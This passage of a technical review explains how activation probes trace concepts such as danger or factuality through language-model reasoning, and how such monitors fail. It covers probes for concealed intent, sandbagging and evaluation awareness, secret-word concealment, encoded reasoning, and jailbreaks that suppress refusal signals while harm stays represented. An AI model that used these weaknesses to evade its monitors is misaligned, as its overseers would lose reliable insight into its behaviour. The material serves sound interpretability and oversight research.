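The gap between 72.0% and 91.3% is good evidence for combining tokens, since both probes used the same kind of classifier. But part of the gap may come from how the researchers trained the probes. Their training texts ended with a phrase such as "The above content is", so the model was about to output a verdict at the final token, which makes that token rather different from ordinary tokens in the middle of a chain of thought. The smaller gap between averages and maxima is harder to interpret because the maximum-based probe was also a larger and more flexible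 classifier.

An earlier abstract by Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported that average pooling and last-token methods "collapse to near-random performance". Rounding caused the collapse for average pooling. The probe's class scores were in the thousands, and its prediction depended on a difference of about 1 between them. The researchers had used bfloat16, a compact number format in which neighbouring values of that size are 8 to 16 apart, so the difference vanished. A trace could lose small differences in the same way, because a raw projection near 400 can only take even values in bfloat16. *The Geometry of Thought* stores its activations in a 16-bit format but converts them to 32 bits before calculating, which avoids adding further rounding errors.

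The curves from the maximum-based probe aren't concept traces in the strict sense, because they aren't projections onto one direction. At each of 12 to 14 layers, a small neural network converts the activation into 256 numbers. The probe keeps the highest value each number has reached so far, takes a weighted sum, and combines the layers into a probability. Some weights are negative, so the probability can fall even though the maxima can't. Suppose one number rises with signs of harm and has a positive weight, and another rises with signs of refusal and has a negative weight. If the output first leans toward helping and then turns to refusal, the second number rises and lowers the probability.

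Replacing the non-linear network with a linear map lowered AUROC by only about one point in each of three Qwen models. The whole calculation is still non-linear because it takes maxima, so the findings about pooling and curve shapes may not apply exactly to a trace along a single direction.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained the probe on existing texts, with labels from the source datasets rather than from the seven models' behaviour. In that respect it is closer to a probe for harmful content than to an outcome probe. They then trained a second classifier, an outcome probe, on the shape of the curve, with the models' behaviour as labels.

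The second classifier used 55 features of the curve. They included:

- the final value, and its ratio to the peak;
- the largest fall from a previous high;
- the share of tokens above 0.7;
- the jump between the end of the prompt and the start of the reasoning;
- how often the curve crossed its own mean.

The comparison was with the final point of the same curve, so any improvement had to come from the rest of the curve or from the second round of training. Across 112 combinations of model, training data and test data on harmfulness, the improvement depended on how good the final point already was:

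| AUROC of the final point | Combinations | Average change | Combinations that improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 70% | 34 | +21.7 points | 34 |
| 70% to 80% | 29 | +6.8 points | 27 |
| 80% or more | 49 | 0.0 points | 28 |

In the strongest group, 17 combinations became significantly better and 14 significantly worse. The shape of the curve is therefore most useful when the probe is applied to unfamiliar data. The large average gain in the weakest group also comes partly from probes that did worse than guessing. With Gemma-4-12B on the Aegis dataset, for example, AUROC rose from 30.7% to 80.2%. A score of 30.7% means that the probe ranked most cases backwards. Reversing its ranking would have given 69.3%, but nobody could have known to do that without labels from Aegis.

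The two tasks shared none of their ten most important features. Predictions of harm relied mostly on where the curve settled, while predictions of mathematical errors relied on how much it fluctuated. A standard public feature set called catch22 performed about as well as the 55 features designed by hand, so the results don't seem to depend on a lucky choice of features.

The results on mathematics were weaker. When the researchers trained the second classifier on one mathematics dataset and tested it on the other, it gave no improvement in the five Llama and Qwen models. An earlier draft had suggested an improvement, but for that draft the researchers had trained and tested classifiers on parts of the same evaluation set and reported the best of three. The two Gemma models improved on one dataset, where their original probes were weakest.

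The most important cases for oversight are those in which the chain of thought looks safe but the response is harmful, and the researchers found 508 of them. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, the final point detected 38.4% of these cases and the full curve detected 42.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Some of these cases may not involve hidden intent. In one, the model planned to suggest harmless prank calls, and then suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker who needed help. An automatic classifier labelled the reasoning safe and the response harmful, but the model might have misjudged what counts as harmless. These results therefore don't show that the shape of a curve can expose reasoning that conceals what a model is about to do.

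### Comparing traces of different lengths

A researcher averaging many traces has to decide which points to average together. If the researcher matches points by step number, the average can change even though no individual trace does, because shorter traces end earlier. Suppose 90 traces have 10 steps and stay at a score of 1, while 10 traces have 50 steps and stay at 5. The average is 1.4 for the first 10 steps and then jumps to 5, when only the longer traces remain.

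Li and colleagues guard against this with a dashed line that shows how many cases reach each step, and they urge caution about the small groups of unsafe prompts. They also shade the range between the lowest and highest scores, which tends to narrow as cases drop out and could look like growing agreement between the traces.

The alternative is to plot each trace against the fraction of the reasoning completed. Li and colleagues did this because they inserted a flawed step near the middle of each chain of thought, which might be step 4 in one chain and step 15 in another. On the relative axis, all the insertions line up near 0.5, so the average trace shows the response more clearly.

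A relative axis blurs anything that happens at a fixed distance from the start. If every model restates the request at step 3 and the danger score peaks there, the peak falls at 0.5 in a chain of 6 steps and at 0.1 in a chain of 30. Averaging the two chains then produces two small bumps instead of one clear peak.

Averaging traces by relative position can also create a pattern that no single trace contains. Suppose the score always jumps from 0 to 1 after step 10, in chains of 20, 40 and 100 steps. As fractions of chain length, the jumps fall at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, so the average rises to a third at 0.1, two thirds at 0.25 and 1 at 0.5. With hundreds of chains of varied lengths, the average would climb smoothly, and a reader might conclude that the score rose gradually within each chain, when it actually jumped in every one.

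The study by Chrabaszcz and colleagues shows how much the axis can matter with real data. They measured how well classifiers could predict the outcome when given only the beginning of the reasoning:

| Part of the reasoning used | AUROC for harm | AUROC for mathematical errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 5% | 90.6% | 85.7% |
| All of it | 94.4% | 84.2% |
| First 50 tokens | 88.8% | 77.7% |
| First 1,000 tokens | 94.3% | 81.6% |
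| First 4,000 tokens | 94.4% | 83.1% |

When progress through a trace is measured as a percentage of its length, mathematical errors seem predictable almost at once, while predictions of harm improve with more reasoning. The pattern reverses when progress is measured in tokens, with predictions of harm levelling off after about 1,000 tokens and predictions of mathematical errors still improving at 4,000. This happens because the mathematics traces varied much more in length. The middle half of them ran from 415 to 2,572 tokens, compared with 448 to 719 for harm, so the first 5% of a mathematics trace could be 21 tokens or 129.

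A percentage also depends on the final length of the reasoning, so nobody can tell that a model is 5% of the way through until it has finished. If long chains of thought tend to end in wrong answers, the number of tokens in the first 5% already helps to predict an error. Chrabaszcz and colleagues removed the token count from the features and argue that length doesn't explain the result. But other features, such as the number of peaks, also tend to increase with length, so removing the token count may not be enough.

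Some classifiers need every trace to have the same number of points. For one comparison, Chrabaszcz and colleagues stretched or compressed each trace to 512 points by interpolation. In a trace of 5,000 tokens, this keeps roughly one point in ten, so a spike at a single token can disappear. Averaging the values around each point would preserve a flattened version of the spike.

When a researcher is studying a particular event, counting steps from that event often works better. Suppose a flawed step inserted at position 8 of a 16-step trace leads the model to finish after 12 steps. Dividing each position by the length of its trace would put the insertion at 0.67 in the altered trace and 0.5 in the original. Counting from the insertion keeps the two traces aligned and shows how many steps the effect lasts, as long as the plot also shows how many traces remain at each distance.

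## Checking that the trace measures the concept

A researcher can compute a trace from any vector, even a random one, so a plausible-looking curve is no evidence that its direction represents the concept. There are five main checks, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples from a different source | The direction fits the quirks of one dataset | Clues that both sources share |
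| Random and shuffled-label directions | Almost any direction would do as well | Anything that varies with the labels, such as length |
| Text with the concept planted at known places | The score moves at the wrong times | A response to vocabulary |
| Text-only baseline | The trace adds nothing to reading the text | Whether the model uses the concept |
| Steering or removal | The direction has no effect on the output | Whether its score tracks the concept in ordinary text |

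Steering comes last because it is the only check that tests whether the direction causally affects what the model writes. It can't replace a text-only baseline, because some directions change the model's output but are not useful for detecting the concept.

### Different sources and random directions

Held-out examples from the same source as the training examples usually share their quirks, so a probe that learned those quirks instead of the concept can still do well on them. Holding out whole sources is safer, as *Represented but misread* (2026) does when testing whether activations reveal who wrote a text. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied format and genre separately to check earlier probes that seemed to detect whether a model was being tested. The probes mostly responded to the standard format that test questions tend to have, and they failed on free-form prompts.

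Datasets from different sources can still share vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* examines probes for malicious requests, which often score almost perfectly across datasets. Removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, so the probes usually scored benign requests above malicious ones. The probes clearly relied on those words, but the edited prompts still contained some signal, since AUROC would otherwise be about 0.5.

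A shuffled-label control repeats the training with the labels randomly reassigned. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used probes to sort descriptions into ten emotions. The best probe was right 63.6% of the time, while the version trained on shuffled labels was right 10.6% of the time, which is about chance. This test is easy to pass because a direction for text length would also pass if the positive examples were longer.

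Shuffling the labels and recomputing the direction gives a more useful comparison curve than using a random vector. The shuffled direction is still a difference between averages of real activations, so, unlike a random vector, it tends to point along directions in which activations vary a lot. If the real trace moves no more than the shuffled ones, its movements may be ordinary variation.

Hsu and colleagues found that random directions can be surprisingly good detectors in Qwen2.5-7B, and they got similar results in three other models on the same 11 tasks. Random directions averaged 66 to 68% over all layers and 87 to 95% at the best layer, where the learned directions reached 98 to 99%. Even a single entry of the activation did about as well as a random direction.

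Even a random direction can separate two groups of examples. Suppose the groups' averages are as far apart as a typical example is from its own group's average. Projecting onto a random direction shrinks both distances by a similar factor, so some separation survives. If the projected scores are bell-shaped, a threshold on them would classify roughly 65% of examples correctly on average. With an independent random direction at each of 28 layers, the best would typically reach about 87%. High accuracy may therefore mean only that the two groups differ a lot.

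### Planting the concept at known places

The checks so far don't test timing, which is the main thing a trace adds to an ordinary classifier. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested timing in *What are They Thinking?* with linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They trained the probes on matched pairs of short texts. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without, both following the sentence structure of a passage from an old book.

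For each concept, they then generated 50 stories of 32 sentences, with three paragraphs of ten sentences joined by two transition sentences. They kept only stories in which a language-model classifier found the concept in the transitions and nowhere else. They ran seven models on the stories and scored the activation at the end of every word.

In Llama-3-8B, the average ambition score rose above the probe's threshold of 0.5 during both transition sentences and fell below it afterwards. It varied more at the start of sentences, partly because the meaning was not yet clear. The other models and concepts showed similar trends. Scoring a running mean of the activations instead made the rises and falls disappear.

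This is good evidence that a single-token score can follow a concept through a long text, but the test has weaknesses. The researchers chose the layer for each model and concept using these same stories. In Llama-3-8B, the chosen layers ranged from 7 for democracy to 31 for investigation. Some of the clean pattern may come from that selection, and measuring how much would require new stories. The planted sentences also always linked paragraphs, so a probe that responded to changes of scene would peak in the same places. Stories with neutral linking sentences would test for this.

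The probes may also have responded to vocabulary. They passed the shuffling checks, as accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers randomised the labels or the input tokens. But a probe detected ambition in the short texts with 87% accuracy from the average of the token vectors at layer 0, which ignores word order and is taken before the model has processed the tokens. Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that the flat running mean shows the models do more than count words. However, the running mean was flat because earlier sentences diluted it, and counting the words in the current sentence alone might produce the same two peaks.

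*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) traces people and places through reasoning that a model wrote in encoded form, without the familiar vocabulary. The score for a concept still peaked near encoded mentions of it, while the score for a random control did not. The direction evidently didn't depend on the ordinary spelling, although the peaks still marked mentions of the concept.

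### Comparing the trace with the text

A trace may rise only because the model has just written words about the concept. A text-only baseline tests this by predicting the label from the text, without access to activations. The usual baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts scaled down for words that occur in most texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats the strongest text-only baseline.

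For some concepts, probes do only slightly better than classifiers based on word counts. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), simple classifiers that used single words and word pairs detected malicious prompts with 84 to 100% accuracy, comparable to the probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that TF-IDF, which uses weighted word counts, came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe in a Gemma model and within 0.03 to 0.08 in a Llama model. In the emotion experiment, TF-IDF was right 54.6% of the time, which is 83% of the way from chance to the best probe's accuracy.

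Activations add more information beyond word counts when the meaning depends on how words combine. For example, "not bad" is praise, although both words are negative on their own. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from TF-IDF.

Probes may also add more to a text-only baseline when the label depends on what a model does. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to predict when a safety classifier would make a mistake. The probes caught 29 to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, while a text-only control caught 7 to 56%. The control trailed by at least 21.6 percentage points in every comparison.

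The baseline text classifier needs enough labelled examples, because a researcher who gives it too few will overestimate what the activations add. On toxicity, the TF-IDF classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reached an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. It also helps to try several kinds of text feature. *Represented but misread* uses letter sequences, words, word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as length and punctuation, and the average input embedding.

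For a trace, the text classifier also needs to be given the same text as the model at each point. In *Why2Speak* (2026), activation probes predicted a decision only slightly better than a text classifier before the model had reasoned, and much better afterwards. But the classifier was meant to measure what the prompt already revealed. The probes' advantage after the reasoning therefore doesn't show that the activations hold more information than the written reasoning, which may state the decision outright.

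A researcher can build a matching text curve as follows:

1. Train the text classifier on the contrastive examples used to learn the direction.
2. At each reasoning step, score the text written so far, and separately score the current step alone.
3. Plot these scores beside the trace and look for places where only the trace moves.

A danger score that rises 20 tokens before the first dangerous word is more informative than one that rises at the word itself. But stock phrases can account for much of what a probe seems to detect. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes and a text classifier to identify the operation each piece of reasoning performed. The probes did better overall in all three models, but on one measure the text classifier was slightly better at recognising decomposition, where a model splits a problem into parts, because models introduce it with predictable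 wording.

Another way to check a trace is to remove text that reveals the concept. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that filtering out tokens that gave away sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy or bias lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. For a trace, it is best to remove the words before running the model. Discarding their scores afterwards is a weaker check because attention has already carried information from those words to later activations.

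The strictest test of whether a probe detects more than the text reveals is to keep the text identical. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, such as "moon". Probes could identify the word from the activations even when the researchers controlled what the models wrote, so a text classifier could not have identified it. But each secret word had its own fine-tuned models, so the probes may have recognised effects of the fine-tuning rather than the word.

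### Comparing the trace with a second model

A trace can outperform word counts simply because language models capture more of a text's meaning. A second language model is therefore a stronger baseline. The researcher learns a direction for the same concept in the second model, runs that model on the first model's text, and compares the two traces. If they rise together, the first model's trace probably reflects what any capable model would represent when processing that text. The first model may still represent the concept, but its trace provides little information beyond the text.

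Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Masked by Consensus*, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict, from the activations at the end of a question, whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on the model's own activations were generally no better than probes on another model's activations on the same question.

That could mean the models have no private information about whether they will succeed. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a sign that the second will succeed also predicts success for the first.

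Ashuach and colleagues next tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none on mathematics. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe retrained this way could have predicted the other model's result and reversed it.

A similar selection would help with traces. If two models read the same reasoning but only one then refuses, a difference between their curves is more likely to reflect private information than a difference averaged over all prompts.

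### Steering and removal

Text baselines show whether a trace contains extra information, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, a researcher can remove the direction from the activation:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

The activation (4, 5, 2) has a projection of 6.4 on the toy danger direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting the component along that direction leaves (0.16, −0.12, 2), whose projection is zero. If this changes the output, the model was using something along that direction. Adding a large multiple of the direction shows only that it can influence the output.

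Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tested whether the computations behind a probe's score are the same as those behind the next token. They used a tool that approximates parts of the model as a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. For each prompt, they listed the features that contributed to the probe score and those that contributed to the next token, then removed different groups. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

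| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| On the probe's list only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| On the next token's list only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| On both lists | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The toxicity score could fall by 60% without changing the next token. This could happen, for example, when a model reads a quoted insult in a harassment report and correctly predicts that the platform removed it, because the model represents toxicity without writing anything toxic.

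The two concepts are less separate than this result suggests. The first two groups exclude shared features, which partly guarantees that removing one group will have little effect on the other measure. Truthfulness depended mostly on the shared features. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe barely changed the truthfulness score. The test also covered only the next token, so the toxicity features might still affect later sentences.

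Some of the features that contributed to the scores were also closely tied to vocabulary or topic. Two first-layer features that responded to slurs and insults accounted for most of the toxicity signal. The most informative sentiment feature responded almost equally to positive and negative text, and one truthfulness feature responded to place names, perhaps because many false statements in the dataset put cities in the wrong country. Identifying the features that cause a probe's score therefore doesn't guarantee that the score measures the intended concept.

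### Why detection and steering come apart

Shafran and Geva explain much of the gap between detection and steering by measuring how a small push along a direction changes P, the total probability of next tokens associated with the concept:

change in P ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

- Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output scores at all. Later layers ignore most directions, and the model's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream.
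- Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when P is one half but only 0.01 when P is 0.0001, so the same push has a fiftieth of the effect when the context makes the concept very unlikely.
- Alignment is the correlation between the tokens that the push promotes and the tokens associated with the concept. It can be negative, in which case the push suppresses the concept.

In experiments, low capacity reduced the effect of pushing along a direction by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. The same direction can also work at one token and fail at another. One experiment used a direction for green with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Capacity was highest at the final word, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Pushing at "green" had an estimated effect 3.2 times as large as pushing at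 the final word.

A direction can detect a concept well without steering the model well. A probe can read a concept from parts of the activation that later layers ignore, or from something that accompanies the concept. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studied conflicts between instructions, the direction expected to separate the cases best had a steering success of only 0.156, while another direction reached 0.530. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) found perfect detection at two layers of a Qwen model, but steering worked 75% of the time at one and 58% at the other. A failed steering test is therefore weak evidence against a trace, especially if the researcher tried only one layer or one kind of prompt.

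Successful steering is also weak evidence that the direction tracks the concept. Hsu and colleagues steered models either at a fixed strength or at a strength that a small learned component computed from each activation. They report these averages over 11 tasks for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Direction | Detection, average over layers | Steering at fixed strength | Steering at learned strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
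| Recursive feature machine | 96.1% | 65.1% | 86.5% |
| Random | 66.4% | 32.0% | 72.4% |
| Single entry of the activation | 66.6% | 29.0% | 64.0% |

In this model, but not the other three, the random direction with learned strengths steered better than the recursive feature machine's direction at a fixed strength. Since the direction was random, much of the useful information must have been in the strengths. Directions learned by two fine-tuning methods showed the same gap between steering and detection. The methods steered Qwen successfully 77 to 79% of the time on ten of the tasks, but their directions detected concepts only 69 to 71% of the time.

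Steering experiments need controls too. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) took a direction from a Gemma model, mapped it into a Qwen model and reduced cases of an unwanted behaviour from 70 to 27 out of 115. But directions transferred between models failed every test of specificity, so the effect may have come from disturbing a sensitive part of the activation space. A fair control applies random directions of the same size at the same layer and compares both the intended effect and any general damage to the text.

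### Counting prompts instead of tokens

Fifty responses of 400 tokens give 20,000 scores, but far fewer independent observations. All the activations in a response depend on the same prompt, and later ones also depend on what the model has already written. If scores from the same response have an average correlation of ρ and each response has m tokens, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent scores by a factor of

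1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 400 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is about 81. The 20,000 scores then carry about as much information as 248 independent ones, so an interval that treats the tokens as independent is nine times too narrow.

The prompt should therefore be the unit of analysis, and multiple responses to the same prompt should stay together. A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies it to 2,474 test prompts of three kinds:

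1. Draw a new set of 2,474 prompts at random from the originals, keeping the number of each kind the same. A prompt can appear more than once or not at all.
2. Compute the result on the new set.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, sort the results, and discard the 25 lowest and 25 highest. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

To compute a bootstrap interval for a trace, researchers resample prompts and keep each prompt's whole curve. To compare the trace with a text baseline, they score both on the same resampled prompts and record the difference. To compare original and altered reasoning, they resample each original together with its altered version. These intervals cover variation between test prompts but not uncertainty in the direction. To include that uncertainty, researchers also have to resample the contrastive examples and relearn the direction each time.

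In tenfold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples, so the ten results aren't independent. Ashuach and colleagues tested their 5% advantage across such folds, which may make it look more certain than it is. The advantage appeared in all nine factual comparisons, but these reused the same three models, so they weren't independent either.

A trace with many steps can also appear to show an effect by chance. If a trace has 100 steps and there is no real effect, about five scores will fall outside their 95% intervals. Neighbouring scores tend to move together, so those five may cluster and look like a real effect. To allow for this, the researcher can record the largest deviation anywhere on the curve in each resample and use the 95th percentile of those values as the width of the band. Choosing the best of 32 layers creates the same problem, which *Why2Speak*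 avoids by using only the training data to choose the layer.

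## Where a single fixed direction fails

A direction can pass every check on one kind of text and still give a misleading trace on another. Tracing a concept along one fixed direction relies on four assumptions: the direction keeps its meaning as the text grows, the concept varies along a line, no other concept varies along the same line, and a direction learned from short examples works on long reasoning. Researchers have found exceptions to all four.

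### When a direction changes meaning during a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied directions for factuality and ethics, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. To find the factuality direction, the researchers used yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to get a direction that separated true answers from false ones. Because they supplied the answers themselves, they could also score answers the model would never have given.

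They summarised the results with a margin, which adds up over all questions

score of the true answer − score of the false answer

A positive margin means that true answers score higher, and a negative one means that the order has reversed.

The factuality direction reversed when the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. On science questions held out of training, false answers now scored higher than true ones. The ethics direction reversed in the same way. Both directions may have represented the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally also the true or ethical one. The researchers therefore retrained the factuality direction with opposite-day examples included, still labelling each answer by whether it was actually true.

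They tested the new direction on two conversations that Gemma hadn't written. One was a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. At several points in each, the researchers scored general questions and questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

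| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The scores also reversed when Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation itself. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. Adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras partly undid the reversal. Science fiction stories changed the scores much less. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, which explains the rapid swings better than a lasting change in what the model knows.

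The evidence comes from only a few conversations, because each one needs its own questions. The researchers also chose the layer partly by how well general questions separated after these conversations, which made them more likely to find that general facts stay stable, but the same pattern appeared across the later layers. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker effect, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change.

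A conversation could also reverse the effect of steering. The researchers tested this with another direction, learned from the token before the answer, that predicted whether the model would say yes. With no conversation, pushing along this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely. Because this direction comes from a different token than the factuality direction, the test doesn't show that the factuality direction's causal role changed.

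A falling factuality trace can therefore mean several things. Suppose a true statement initially scores +4 and a false one −4:

| What changes | True statement | False statement | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | +4 | −4 | +8 |
| The context lowers every score | +1 | −7 | +8 |
| The model represents factuality along another, perpendicular direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model now treats the false statement as true | −4 | +4 | −8 |

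An ordinary trace scores only what the model writes. If the model writes the true statement, the trace falls in all three cases. Lampinen and colleagues observed the first kind of change in the consciousness conversation, where the scores for true and false answers both shifted down somewhat.

General facts help tell these cases apart. If the direction still separates true general statements from false ones while the scores for statements about the topic reverse, it probably still represents factuality, and the model now represents different statements about the topic as true. If the direction also stops separating general statements, the model probably now represents factuality along a different direction. The two long conversations fit the first explanation better. But they don't rule out a change in how the model encodes factuality for that one topic, so a stable score for general facts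 can't fully validate a trace about chakras.

### When a concept doesn't lie on a line

Some concepts need more than one number to represent them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible because each can vary independently. A position on a circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

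"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" found circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in calendar order. It also tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, changing only the starting day's position on the circle, with the rest of the activation set to its average, affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 questions correctly, so a model can have a geometric pattern without being able to use it for a task.

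Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a researcher learns a Monday direction by contrasting Monday with the other six days. The other days' average lies directly opposite Monday, so the direction points from the centre of the circle to Monday. The days then have these scores:

| Direction | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
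| Monday | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Perpendicular to Monday | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

In a story that runs from Monday to Sunday, the Monday trace falls until Thursday, stays flat on Friday and then rises. Sunday gets the same score as Tuesday, so a reader might think the story had returned to Tuesday. Adding the second direction distinguishes the days, because no two share both scores. Engels and colleagues point out that the circle is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane. A trace along one direction captures only one of that plane's two dimensions.

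A concept with ordered levels can also follow a curve. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, for five levels of each of ten attributes, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They drew a line from the first level to the last and measured how far the middle levels lay from it, on a scale from 0 (on the line) to 1 (the displacement is perpendicular to the line). Every middle level scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7.

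These numbers may not carry over to language models. The activations are updates that one part of an image model adds, and some of the sequences, such as caterpillar to butterfly, are stages of a process rather than amounts of one property. But if danger followed a similar curve in a language model, the choice of contrastive examples would matter a great deal. Suppose five levels of danger lie on a semicircle:

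| Level of danger | Activation | Score on none-to-mild direction | Score on none-to-extreme direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | (4, 2) | 4.5 | 2 |
| Moderate | (5, 5) | 6.7 | 5 |
| Severe | (4, 8) | 7.2 | 8 |
| Extreme | (0, 10) | 4.5 | 10 |

A direction learned by contrasting only harmless and mildly dangerous text would give a trace that falls as the danger goes from severe to extreme. The direction learned from harmless and extremely dangerous text doesn't have this problem, even though the middle levels lie far from its line. A concept whose levels lie along a curve can therefore still be traced with a single direction, as long as the scores rise with the concept. Testing the direction on intermediate and extreme examples would show whether they do.

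Fitting a smooth curve to the examples creates a different problem, because the points between them may not represent anything in the model. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" moved the representation of Tuesday slightly toward Monday, as if the circle represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of a similar size to those from clock times.

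Gupta and colleagues then asked the model to complete sentences about when a train leaves on a given day. Moving the day's activation halfway around the circle toward a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along a time-of-day direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model represented the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

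Uncertainty about the day mostly moved activations toward the centre of the circle. The distance from the centre fell by 21 to 27% when a prompt treated two days as equally likely instead of committing to one. A lower Monday score can therefore mean that the model represents another day or that it is less certain about Monday. A score halfway between two examples needn't represent a halfway amount of the concept. Because days are discrete, these results don't rule out meaningful intermediate values for danger or honesty.

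### When one direction mixes two concepts

Researchers often learn a safety direction by contrasting harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. These groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the direction can represent either or both.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. They compared activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction and the last formatting token before the reply. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful requests mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the formatting, they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless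 requests showed the opposite pattern.

The first position appears to reflect mainly harmfulness, and the second mainly refusal. The researchers computed a direction at each position using the difference of means. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

An ordinary steering test might not reveal the difference between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction up to 100%. Zhao and colleagues changed the task so that the two directions would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction moved the answer toward "Certainly", as though the request had become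 harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

If this separation also holds during reasoning, an equal mix of the two directions would give these readings:

| Request | Harmfulness | Refusal | Equal mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful and refused | High | High | High |
| Harmful but accepted | High | Low | Medium |
| Harmless but refused | Low | High | Medium |
| Harmless and accepted | Low | Low | Low |

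A trace that mixes harmfulness and refusal can't distinguish a successful attack from an unnecessary refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) lowered the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful, but that persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. A trace that mostly measured refusal would fall in both cases.

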